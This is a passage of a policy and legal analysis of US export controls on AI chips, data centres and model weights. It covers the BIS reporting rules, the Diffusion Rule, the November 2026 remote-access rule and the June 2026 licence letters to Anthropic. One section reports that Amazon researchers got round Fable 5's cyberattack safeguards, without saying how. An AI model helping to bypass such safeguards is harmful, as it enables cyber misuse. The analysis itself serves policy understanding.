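BIS accepted comments until 11 October 2024. Trade associations mostly complained about how often companies would have to report. The software industry's association, SIIA (2024), warned that quarterly reports would significantly burden developers' operations. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, or CCIA (2024), supported the aim but asked for reports once or twice a year and for safeguards on the process. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued in *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) that BIS had not justified a quarterly schedule, and it recommended annual reports.

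BIS estimated that all the companies together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months' work for one full-time employee. The true figure could be several times higher, since lawyers and security staff would probably check every answer, but the burden would still be minor for a company that can afford 100,000 chips.

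Annual reports also seem too slow, based on the calculation above. A company could decide on a training run a month after its yearly report, finish it 29 days later and hold the weights for ten months before BIS heard about them. Reports every six months, each covering the following six months, would shorten the delay and might have been a reasonable compromise.

Omaar (2024), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, asked BIS in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* to adjust the reporting requirements for open-source models so that they wouldn't be at a disadvantage. A practical reason to do so is that asking how a developer keeps its weights secret is pointless once it has published them for anyone to download. The question still makes sense before publication, while the developer is deciding whether the model is safe to release.

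Other groups supported the duty or wanted to expand it. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, praised the reporting process as well designed in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models*. In *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, Chaudhry (2024), writing for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, asked for broader quarterly reports, a registry of chips and a confidential channel through which employees could report information to the government. The last two would have addressed the proposal's main weakness, its reliance on what companies said about themselves. BIS could have checked a company's cluster report against the registry, and an employee could have told BIS that the security described in a report didn't exist.

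### Honest reports of poor security

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Its researchers keep copies of the weights on their laptops, anyone on the team can copy the weights without a second person's approval, and nobody monitors outgoing traffic. The company falls short even of RAND's SL2. It reports all of this to BIS accurately and within 30 days.

Under the proposed rule, a company that keeps its model weights on laptops would comply as long as it reported this by the deadline. BIS could ask for clarification, but the rule would not let it order the company to remove the weights from the laptops. A company that protected its weights to SL4 but missed the reporting deadline would violate the rule.

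Honest reports would still have had some uses. BIS planned to use them to judge which models were secure enough for defence products, so the careless developer might have lost military business. The government could also have warned the company privately, or used the reports to argue for a law requiring security measures. A manager who has to describe poor security to a federal agency may decide to fix it first. But the reports were confidential, so customers and investors would not have learned of the problem and could not have put pressure on the company.

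BIS could have made the answers more useful by asking specific questions, such as how many people can copy the weights and whether one person can do it alone. Companies are likely to answer an open question about "measures taken" with lists of products and policies, which are hard to compare. The proposal left the exact questions to later instructions.

### How the duty ended

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through *Executive Order 14148* (2025). The new order revoked dozens of Biden's orders and gave no reason specific to AI. It also required two White House councils to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders. The reporting duty had existed for less than 15 months, and the only collection BIS publicly described was the January 2024 survey.

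Three days later, *Executive Order 14179* (2025) directed White House advisers to identify actions under the old order that might conflict with the new policy of American AI dominance. Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, and to grant any available exemptions in the meantime. The order did not mention the BIS proposal, but a new reporting duty for the leading developers was an obvious candidate for suspension, revision or rescission.

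The proposal seems to have lapsed. In early 2026, an independent tracker of federal rules listed no final version of the bureau's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. Such a tracker can miss documents, and there is no clear public record of a formal withdrawal. Whether the proposal lapsed or was withdrawn makes little practical difference, since a proposed rule does not bind anyone until the agency issues it in final form.

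Another part of section 4.2, which covered how cloud providers check foreign customers, relied on emergency powers. In a letter to Congress, printed as *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), Trump noted that the underlying national emergency over malicious cyber activity remained in effect.

BIS also still has the power to send surveys, because that power comes from the Defense Production Act and the 2012 delegation, and Trump's order revoked neither. The bureau could question developers about their security again without a new law. It could even be doing so now, and outsiders might not know because the answers are confidential. Executive Order 14110 no longer gives any federal body a right to regular reports. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 relies on voluntary cooperation, and some states have introduced their own reporting duties.

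## Data centre security as a condition for exporting AI chips

The reporting duty applied to developers in the United States. The government has more leverage over data centres abroad, because the leading AI chips are American designs and operators that want them must accept BIS's terms. Those terms have had two aims, site security and customer control. The data centre should be hard to break into, so that nobody steals the chips or the model weights stored there, and the operator must not serve companies that BIS would not allow to buy the chips.

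Keeping intruders out of a data centre requires different measures, such as guards, from preventing rentals to customers who shouldn't have access, which requires customer checks. The rules of 2024 and early 2025 emphasised site security, but by the end of 2026 customer controls had replaced most of those requirements.

Most of the unwelcome customers come from Country Group D:5, the US export rules' list of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, which includes China, Russia and Iran. "Embargoed countries" here also includes Macau, which the rules treat the same way. The rules classify a company by where it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company counts as Chinese.

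### Chips in exchange for security

In October 2022, BIS first required licences to export AI chips to China. A year later it extended the requirement to more countries, including most of the Middle East, and to companies from embargoed countries wherever they operated. Suppliers then needed licences to ship advanced chips to data centres in the Gulf.

In October 2024, BIS introduced the Data Center Validated End User programme for such data centres. A validated end user is a foreign company that US officials have approved in advance, so suppliers can ship to it without applying for a licence each time. BIS had run a similar programme for other goods since 2007, and the new version kept much of its framework but added requirements for data centres. Any operator that needed a licence could join if it accepted security conditions, except those in D:5 countries.

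The AI Diffusion Rule made this exchange central to American policy three months later. The rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), required a licence to send the most advanced chips anywhere in the world, but relaxed this requirement depending on the buyer, the quantity and the security in place. It measured quantities in total processing performance (TPP), the unit of computing power in US export rules. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800.

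| Buyer | What it could receive |
|---|---|
| Companies based in the United States or 18 close partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, for sites in those places | Generally as many chips as it wanted, after certifying how it would use them |
| Other buyers, small orders | 26,900,000 TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) without a licence, after the exporter notified BIS |
| Other buyers, large orders | Licensed chips, counted against a quota for the country |
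| Validated end users | Much larger quantities, outside the country's quota |
| Companies from embargoed countries | No change to the existing strict rules |

An operator in a country that had used up its quota could still grow by becoming validated. For a company short of chips, that is probably a better reason to improve its security than the threat of a fine. BIS offered two kinds of validated status. Companies from the close partners could apply for universal status, which covered sites in many countries. Companies from anywhere except the embargoed countries could apply for national status, which covered one country and came with a limit on chips.

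BIS expected American developers to need large clusters abroad and to store their models there to serve foreign customers well. It saw a risk that these models could be stolen even in allied countries with good export controls, so it wanted the most advanced American weights to leave the country "only under stringent security conditions".

To buy AI chips without a licence, a company in a partner country already had to certify that it would not rent outsiders enough computing power to train one of the most advanced models.

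### The security annex

Supplement No. 10 to part 748 of the export regulations contained the conditions for validated data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) groups the main conditions under five headings and notes that the list is incomplete. The right-hand column gives examples of what an inspector might ask for under each heading, not the supplement's wording.

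| Heading | Threat | Evidence an inspector might want |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | A hostile state buys influence over the operator | Names of shareholders, lenders and board members |
| FedRAMP High for chips and data | Intruders who use ordinary weaknesses | An independent audit |
| AI-specific cybersecurity | Theft of model weights | Where the weights are, who can copy them, how fast data can leave |
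| Supply chain | Equipment altered before delivery | Lists of suppliers, delivery and inspection records |
| Personnel | Insiders | Screening records and lists of who may enter |

FedRAMP High was the cyber baseline, but its controls also cover building access, visitors, staff screening and incident reports, so it brought in substantial physical security and reporting requirements. The AI-specific requirements had to address model weights, which FedRAMP High barely covers. They would have mattered most to a developer deciding whether to store a frontier model in someone else's data centre.

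Different companies may own a data centre, guard it, own the chips, run the network and rent the computing power, so BIS also had to decide which to hold responsible. It required the chips' owner to apply. If that company could not vouch for everything, it had to name the others, and BIS could demand written assurances from them. This gave BIS a single company to question, though the chips' owner may have little power over the data centre's owner.

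Most of the rule had a compliance date of 15 May 2025, but the date for paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of the annex was 15 January 2026. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes the delayed requirements as the baseline security obligations for validated end users. Validated status was available as soon as BIS published the rule, so an operator could in principle have received chips up to a year before it had to meet those obligations. Some delay was reasonable, since a company can't replace its suppliers or rebuild a site in four months, but BIS could have allowed the chips to be exported in stages as the work progressed.

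### Non-enforcement and the Gulf deals

The annex was never tested in practice, because BIS announced on 12 May 2025, three days before the main compliance date, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025), American allies and AI companies had objected strongly, arguing that the rule could weaken competitiveness and hold back innovation. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* (2025) points out that the favoured group had left out friendly countries such as Iceland, Israel and much of the EU. BIS dropped the whole rule, including the requirements for locks and staff checks, although these complaints were about quotas and country groups.

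BIS issued new guidance about chip suppliers' customers the next day. In one document, summarised by Mondaq, it warned suppliers about cloud companies that train AI models for firms from embargoed countries, because such training was a sign that the chips might end up helping with weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A foreign company that did the training could be added to the Entity List. BIS also told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. A site of that size can run roughly 7,000 H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling and other equipment.

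Site security remained a condition in individual deals. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised two state-backed Gulf companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. It made the sales conditional on what it called rigorous security and reporting requirements, but its announcement did not specify them. Private terms can be stricter than a general rule and can be tailored to a particular building, but outsiders cannot compare them with the annex, and other operators cannot tell what they would have to do to get the same treatment.

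BIS gave the Emirates a special position in its regulations in July 2026 and kept it in the November rule. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that most shipments of advanced chips there need a licence, which BIS presumes it will grant, but that shipments need none if the buyer and all the users are on a list of approved companies. Legal 500 calls this favourable treatment, while Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) presents it as a new restriction. Legal 500 seems closer to the practical effect, since the approved companies are in much the same position as validated end users, although they remain subject to the new limits on Chinese customers.

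### Sales to China itself

The last paragraphs of the security annex were due to take effect on 15 January 2026. On that day, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) instead published a rule that made it easier to sell AI chips to China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that BIS would refuse licences for Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips with case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of about 15,800, but Nvidia's B200 exceeds the limit at about 36,000.

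An exporter that wants this treatment has to meet several conditions:

- The buyer must check its customers rigorously and prevent unauthorised remote access.
- The application must list remote users who are in, or whose ultimate parents are in, China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela.
- It must describe the buyer's physical security and promise that the site will limit how customers rent its chips for training or running AI models.
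- An independent laboratory must test the chips in the United States before they leave.
- Total shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker ships to American customers, and the sales may not delay American orders.

The laboratory condition covers only the chips, not the security of the data centre in China. The laboratory, which must have its headquarters in the United States, checks that the chips' speed and memory match the application, and it may test a sample it has chosen from each batch. This prevents an exporter from shipping a more powerful chip under an H200 licence.

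BIS asks for "sufficient security procedures" at the data centre but names no standard such as FedRAMP High. This matters less in China than it would elsewhere, because a data centre there is unlikely to be able to refuse its own government, so physical security would not keep the chips from Chinese intelligence. It can at most stop other unauthorised users, such as a company on the Entity List that persuades staff to let it in, and so it now serves as part of customer control.

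Under the January rule, BIS would consider an H200 licence for a Chinese company's data centre in Shanghai, but it still presumed it would refuse one for the same company's data centre in Malaysia. The company could, however, rent chips in Malaysia from another company.

### The remote access rule

Renting AI chips abroad had become a large business. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the top importers of advanced AI chips, with imports well above what one would expect from their economies. Some of the chips were probably smuggled on to China. Many others stayed in local data centres whose customers were Chinese companies.

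The Diffusion Rule had addressed such rentals indirectly, through its control on model weights. A Chinese company that trained an advanced model on rented chips would obtain controlled weights, so BIS presumed that certain rentals would lead to an illegal export. That reasoning no longer applied once BIS stopped enforcing the rule.

BIS released a replacement on 15 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule was published and took effect on 19 November. As an interim final rule, it already binds companies, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and may still change the text.

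The main provision is a new section of the export regulations, 744.24. Under it, anyone who sends advanced AI chips or servers to a data centre outside the United States needs a licence if they know that the data centre gives, or will give, companies from embargoed countries access to more than 12,000,000 TPP (total processing performance, a measure of computing power). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) judges each application on its merits. A foreign manufacturer can't avoid the requirement by building the chips into its own servers.

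Section 744.24 contains no test of how well the data centre guards its chips. If an operator in Portugal has excellent security but rents 900 H100s to a company in Shenzhen, its suppliers need a licence under the section. A nearby operator with poor security and no such customers can order any number of chips without a licence.

The rule goes further for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unusually high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Advanced chips sent to these five countries now need a licence whatever their use. BIS considers the effect on national security, how well the country enforces its own export controls, and whether it cooperates with BIS. Companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the buyers, users, products, quantities and dates each month. The exemption doesn't cover remote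 access, so section 744.24 still applies to an American cloud company in Malaysia that rents too much computing power to Chinese customers.

When BIS rescinded the Diffusion Rule, it removed the country quotas, the control on model weights and the validated end-user programme for data centres. The older validated end-user programme for other goods remains, according to the National Law Review. A foreign operator therefore no longer has a general way to obtain more chips by proving that its site is secure. BIS can still write security conditions into individual licences, but people outside the negotiation may never see them.

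### How much computing 12,000,000 TPP is

A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Chips multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total in one step, which counts as two operations. For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP

With 8-bit numbers the chip is about twice as fast, but each operation counts for half as much:

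1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

The result is almost the same. TPP thus avoids a weakness of the cluster threshold in Executive Order 14110, which could mean 50,000 or 100,000 chips depending on the arithmetic. The number of H100s at the new threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 = 758.3

An operator can therefore rent up to 758 H100s to companies from embargoed countries without exceeding the limit. The National Law Review uses the slightly higher TPP for 8-bit numbers, which lowers the maximum to 757. Its figures for newer hardware show that even a small installation can exceed the limit.

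| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low and says the Diffusion Rule let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. The two thresholds measure different things, since the old one limited what a customer could buy in a year and the new one limits the computing power that Chinese and other restricted customers can use at a data centre. Still, few sizeable commercial data centres could ignore the new threshold.

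A cluster of 758 H100s is small compared with what a frontier model needs. At 40% of their theoretical speed, the chips would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, and about a year to perform 10^25. But BIS wants to prevent restricted companies from running advanced models as well as training them, and it mentions weapons design, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

A low threshold also makes it harder to split a large order. A Chinese company that wanted 75,000 H100s without any supplier needing a licence would have to spread them over about a hundred operators. Their sites couldn't work as one, because the rule adds up computing power across "linked data centres", which share resources and workloads as a unified whole, even if the link is only digital. Counting linked sites together works well against training, where chips have to exchange data constantly, but less well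 against running a finished model, because separate groups of chips can answer different users' questions without being connected.

Chips rented to different customers at one site also count towards a single total. If three Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s in the same data centre, the operator is providing 900, or about 14.2 million TPP. It is less clear whether the length of the rental matters. TPP measures speed, not the amount of work, so on a literal reading 900 chips rented for a weekend count as much as 900 rented for a year. An operator with many short-term customers would then have to check its total every day. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the way the total is calculated among the points on which companies should comment.

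### What sellers and operators have to do

A seller needs a licence to ship the chips only if it knows about the forbidden use, but "knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly likely, so sellers can't protect themselves by not asking. BIS expects them to obtain and keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre refuses to answer or can't, BIS presumes that the seller knew, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

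The checks can extend to the clients of a data centre's customers. According to Holland & Knight, BIS also counts access by a customer from an unrestricted country who trains models for a Chinese company, takes part in such training, or provides the company with models. A chip seller in California may therefore have to find out what a start-up in Jakarta does for its clients. The start-up has little reason to tell the data centre, and the data centre may have promised to keep its customers' business confidential.

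After delivery, whoever has the chips is responsible for getting any licence required. If a data centre bought them for permitted customers and later rents too many to Chinese companies, it needs a licence for the change, even if it had no part in importing them. Sellers that ship without a licence must tell the buyer about this duty in advance. BIS can also notify a company in writing that particular shipments need a licence.

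The rule gives existing data centres that were already providing more than the threshold 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue. The deadline is 17 February 2027, about four weeks after the comment period closes. Data centres that miss it "face future export restrictions", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Legal 500 notes that the rule doesn't specify what happens to a data centre that applies in time but is still waiting for an answer.

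Operators do not need the licence if restricted companies use the chips only for commercial recommender systems, such as software that picks the next video on a social network or suggests products in an online shop. BIS considers these systems less dangerous. The exception still requires a report to BIS. The software must be designed and used only to rank, filter or suggest items to users, and systems that generate new content do not qualify.

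Compliance with the exception will probably be hard to check, because the same H100 can switch from ranking videos to training a language model without any visible change to the building. An honest company may also have trouble staying within the exception, because shops and social networks increasingly use one model both to choose advertisements and to write them.

An older rule, section 744.23, adds a second test. Since October 2023, it has required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" from an embargoed country. BIS now says this has always covered a data centre abroad if such an entity is its main remote user, with more than half of its total computing power. The two tests cover different kinds of data centre, as these hypothetical examples show.

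| H100s in the data centre | Rented to Chinese companies | Above 12,000,000 TPP? | Main user Chinese? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400, all to one company | No (6.3 million) | Yes (80%) |
| 10,000 | 600, all to one company | No (9.5 million) | No (6%) |
| 10,000 | 900, all to one company | Yes (14.2 million) | No (9%) |
| 5,000 | 3,000, all to one company | Yes (47.5 million) | Yes (60%) |

The operator in the last row must apply for a licence to keep serving its customer, but by applying it would disclose to BIS that the original export may have been illegal. BIS advises companies in that position to report themselves.

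### Whether BIS may regulate computing as a service

Many lawyers were surprised to learn that such rentals might have been illegal for three years. Mondaq recounts that in the October 2023 rule, BIS worried that China could use rented computing power to get round its controls, and wrote that it was still considering a regulatory response. This suggests that BIS did not think it had already prohibited the rentals. The National Law Review mocks the new reading as a conjuring trick, and Morrison Foerster describes BIS's claims about past deals as contestable. BIS can reply that "for" is a broad word, and that when a company uses most of a data centre, the chips were bought for that company. This is a plausible reading of the words, but a much weaker basis for punishing companies that relied on BIS's earlier statements.

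The wider dispute is whether BIS may regulate chip rentals at all. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it control exports, re-exports and transfers of items within a foreign country. BIS used to treat rentals as a service outside its regulations because a rented chip doesn't move and the customer receives only the results of a calculation.

The November rule avoids directly controlling the service by regulating the chips instead. Export rules have long restricted goods according to what the buyer will do with them, so requiring a licence for new chips bound for a data centre with Chinese customers is fairly conventional. For chips already delivered, BIS relies on the concept of a transfer within a country, which in export law includes a change of use. BIS therefore treats an operator's switch from permitted to forbidden customers as a transfer, even if the chips do not move.

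That reasoning is weakest where BIS has set the shortest deadline, because a data centre that served Chinese companies before the rule and still serves them hasn't changed anything. WilmerHale points out that BIS doesn't identify which prohibition the 90-day licence would lift. The threat of "future export restrictions" may avoid this problem, since BIS can deny an operator new chips without first proving a violation involving the old ones. This threat is probably enough for most operators, because a data centre that can't buy the next generation of chips will soon lose its customers.

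Congress has considered a clearer legal basis, the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the 2018 law to remote access through cloud services. BIS had lobbied for the bill, and the current Congress has described it as an expansion of the bureau's authority. It has had some support from both parties but has not become law. Opponents of the rule can ask why BIS sought a power it now claims it already had. Supporters can answer that agencies often seek a law to settle a doubtful point, and that failure to pass a bill doesn't change what the existing law means. The objection is stronger for existing data centres than for new shipments. In either case, the rule would be hard to challenge in court, because the 2018 law exempts BIS's export decisions from the usual judicial review of federal agencies.

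Even with a secure legal basis, the November rule would leave one large gap. Chips in an American data centre have not been exported, so the rule doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting them there. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have partly covered this case. American cloud companies would have had to identify their foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal relied on emergency powers, which don't depend on an export, but the department had not made it final when President Biden left office. Such a rule would give the government information about these customers, but it would not cover a Malaysian operator with no American owner, which the November rule does cover.

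## Model weights as an export-controlled item

Export controls on model weights cover things a developer does on purpose, such as sending the weights to a customer in Brazil, storing a copy abroad or giving a foreign colleague access. Rules against theft, by contrast, require the developer to keep intruders out. A developer can therefore break export law even if its weights are completely safe from theft. If it makes no such transfers, it needs no export license, even if its security is poor.

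The US government has twice tried to control transfers of AI models. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 covered the weights of the most advanced models. In June 2026, the Commerce Department went further by requiring a licence for access to two models whose weights stayed on the developer's servers.

### Classification 4E091

American export rules give each type of controlled item a classification number. In the Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created number 4E091 for the weights of AI models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) counted towards the total, but collecting and preparing the data did not.

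BIS chose weights because the other parts of a model are easier to obtain. Developers often publish their designs, and a competitor can work out much of the supporting code, but producing the weights takes thousands of advanced chips running for months. Someone who has the weights can also remove a model's safeguards more easily than an ordinary customer.

Sending such weights anywhere in the world required a licence unless an exception applied. The main exception was for companies based in the United States or the 18 partner countries. They could receive weights without a licence anywhere except the embargoed countries, if they stored them in a facility that met paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of the rule's security annex. The facility didn't have to belong to a validated end user. For companies based elsewhere, BIS's default was to refuse a licence.

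The exception made protection against theft a condition of transferring weights abroad. The rule did not stop a developer from keeping the same weights on a laptop in San Francisco.

Weights trained abroad could fall under the rule too if the developer had used chips subject to American export law. A French company that trained a large enough model in Paris on Nvidia chips would have needed BIS's permission to sell the weights to a Brazilian company.

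BIS did not control published weights. In January 2025, it knew of no open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged that the benefits of open release outweighed the risks for the time being. Because BIS saw little point in controlling a closed model that was weaker than one already available for download, the threshold would rise as open-weight models improved.

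Users could fine-tune a published model without bringing it under the rule, using up to 2 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the operations needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. The 25% figure was higher when matching the best published model took more than 8 × 10^25 operations.

| Operations needed to match the best published model | Control on closed models starts at | Extra training allowed on a published model |
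|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 2 × 10^25 |
| 9 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 2.25 × 10^25 |
| 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | 7.5 × 10^25 |

The rule put no new limits on using a model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive answers. BIS wanted to control where the weights were while still letting people around the world use the models. It never enforced the weight control and removed it in November 2026.

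### The letters to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its most capable model, Mythos 5, with safeguards against use in cyberattacks. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, The Straits Times, 2026). Researchers at Amazon then found a way round the safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told officials about it.

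Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick responded on 12 June with an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a single company that particular exports need a licence. Anthropic needed a licence to make either model available to any foreign person, including its foreign employees in the United States. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. The company could not reliably identify foreign users at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. It objected that the Amazon method had found only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Two days later, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic in an open letter.

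Access returned in stages.

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | Commerce allows access for trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the restrictions | Commerce lifts the restrictions |
| 1 July | Begins to return, with more safeguards | Available only to approved US organisations |

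According to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026), the trusted partners were more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. On the same day, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of a new model to a small group of partners, apparently without any such letter.

Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, describes the 30 June decision as clearing both models for wider access. However, Mythos 5 was not fully released. Anthropic says it will coordinate with the government before giving the model to more partners at home and abroad (MLex, *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). The government therefore kept some influence over who could use Mythos 5 after lifting the formal restriction.

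The effects extended well beyond Anthropic. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron warned of the economic damage if the United States could cut off access "from one day to the next". The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules. A company that had built a product on Fable 5 had no published standard from which to predict the shutdown.

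### The stated grounds

Lutnick's letter cited two legal powers. One comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

The other is section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which allows BIS to require a licence for particular exports when there is an unacceptable risk that they will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick wrote that officials feared such users could deploy Anthropic's models. In Mondaq's view, that fear has some factual basis, because the models can reportedly find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

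The licence requirement was much broader than the concern behind it. According to Mondaq, it is unprecedented to use these grounds for a requirement that covers every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. The government could defend this breadth by arguing that a ban limited to Chinese and Russian customers would be easy to avoid, since an intelligence service can open an account through a front company in Canada. But the service could also use a front company in Texas, where a method of getting round the safeguards would work equally well for American staff.

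It is also unclear how much the bypass mattered. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that officials were partly worried about a China-linked group that had gained access to Mythos and might imitate it through distillation. The report had a single source, and Anthropic said the government had never raised the issue. If the report was true, identifying and blocking the group would have been more direct than banning all foreigners.

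### Four hard cases

The Diffusion Rule and the June letter treat the same situations differently. The first two rows apply to a closed model large enough to fall under 4E091.

| Case | Diffusion Rule | Letter of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign engineer on a developer's permanent staff in California | No licence needed | Licence needed |
| A foreign customer who uses the model only through an API | No licence needed | Licence needed |
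| An open-weight model anyone can download | No licence needed | Not covered |
| A fine-tuned copy of a closed model, held abroad | Depends on who receives it and where they store it | Unclear |

Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export". Permanent residents generally don't count as foreign nationals under this rule, so it mostly affects people on temporary visas. BIS exempted permanent employees of companies based in the United States or a partner country from its control on model weights, regardless of the employee's nationality. The exemption would not have covered a visiting researcher from a Chinese university.

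Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, says in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration generally exempted emerging technologies from deemed export controls because of the effect on American business. The effect on an AI company could be severe, since foreign researchers might need a licence to use a model they had built. Nationality is also a poor measure of insider risk, because American employees can sell weights too.

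Under the Diffusion Rule, a bank in Mexico could use a controlled model through an API as long as the weights stayed on the developer's servers. Under the June letter, the same use counted as an export. A company that offers a model to the public would therefore have to check the nationality of every user, including those in the United States. An address or a credit card does not prove citizenship, and an app built on the model may have thousands of users who have no direct contact with the model's developer.

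The control excluded published weights, so a developer with a closed model above the threshold would have needed a licence to sell the weights to one Brazilian company, but not to publish them for the whole world. BIS accepted this because open release, unlike a private sale, lets small companies adapt the models and independent researchers examine them for risks. But if a model is sufficiently dangerous, publishing it is worse than selling it to one company, because anyone can then obtain the weights.

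Suppose a German bank has a copy of a closed model covered by 4E091 and fine-tunes it on its own records. The copy remains controlled, even if the bank compresses it or does the fine-tuning on chips that export law doesn't cover. The bank could have moved the copy to a branch in Brazil without a licence if the storage there met the security conditions. To sell it to a Brazilian competitor, the bank would have needed a licence, which BIS would by default have refused.

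If a published model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train and was the best available, the bank could fine-tune a copy with another 1.5 × 10^25. The total would pass 10^26, but the extra training would be below the limit of 2.25 × 10^25, or 25% of the original. The June letter had no such formula and only named two models, which leaves open how much a customer would have to change a copy before it became a different model.

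Since BIS removed 4E091, closed weights have had no classification of their own. A developer can probably send them to most countries without a licence, provided the recipient and intended use are not restricted on other grounds. But after the June episode, the developer can't rule out a letter about its next model.

### Whether access is an export

The main legal objection to the June letter is that nothing was exported. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that the weights of such models stay in the United States and that foreign customers gain access to a capability without possessing the technology. Three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, support this distinction by treating remote use of software as outside export control when the customer receives no underlying technology or source code. According to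 Mondaq, companies have relied widely on the opinions, which were still on the bureau's website after the letter went out.

The government's best reply is probably that the model's answers can contain controlled technology. Export law covers information as well as goods, so an American engineer who explains a controlled manufacturing process to a foreign client by telephone may need a licence. It would be strange if the engineer could avoid this requirement by having a model give the same explanation.

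This reply justifies controlling certain answers, but hardly the whole model. Most of what Fable 5 produced for foreign users was presumably ordinary text and code. Export law also defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use a particular item, and Mondaq notes that the letter doesn't identify such an item. The Diffusion Rule avoided this problem by giving weights their own classification.

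The Commerce Department could also argue that Congress gave it power over emerging technologies because older categories don't fit them. But that power still concerns exports and transfers, so it does not settle whether using a model through an API counts as either. The Remote Access Security Act, which Congress has not passed, raises doubt about the bureau's authority over API use, as it does for chip rentals.

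Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a court to strike down the letter, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's powers. The 2018 law limits judicial review, but American courts can sometimes still hear a claim that an agency acted entirely outside its authority. Because the department has lifted the restrictions, the court may find the case moot.

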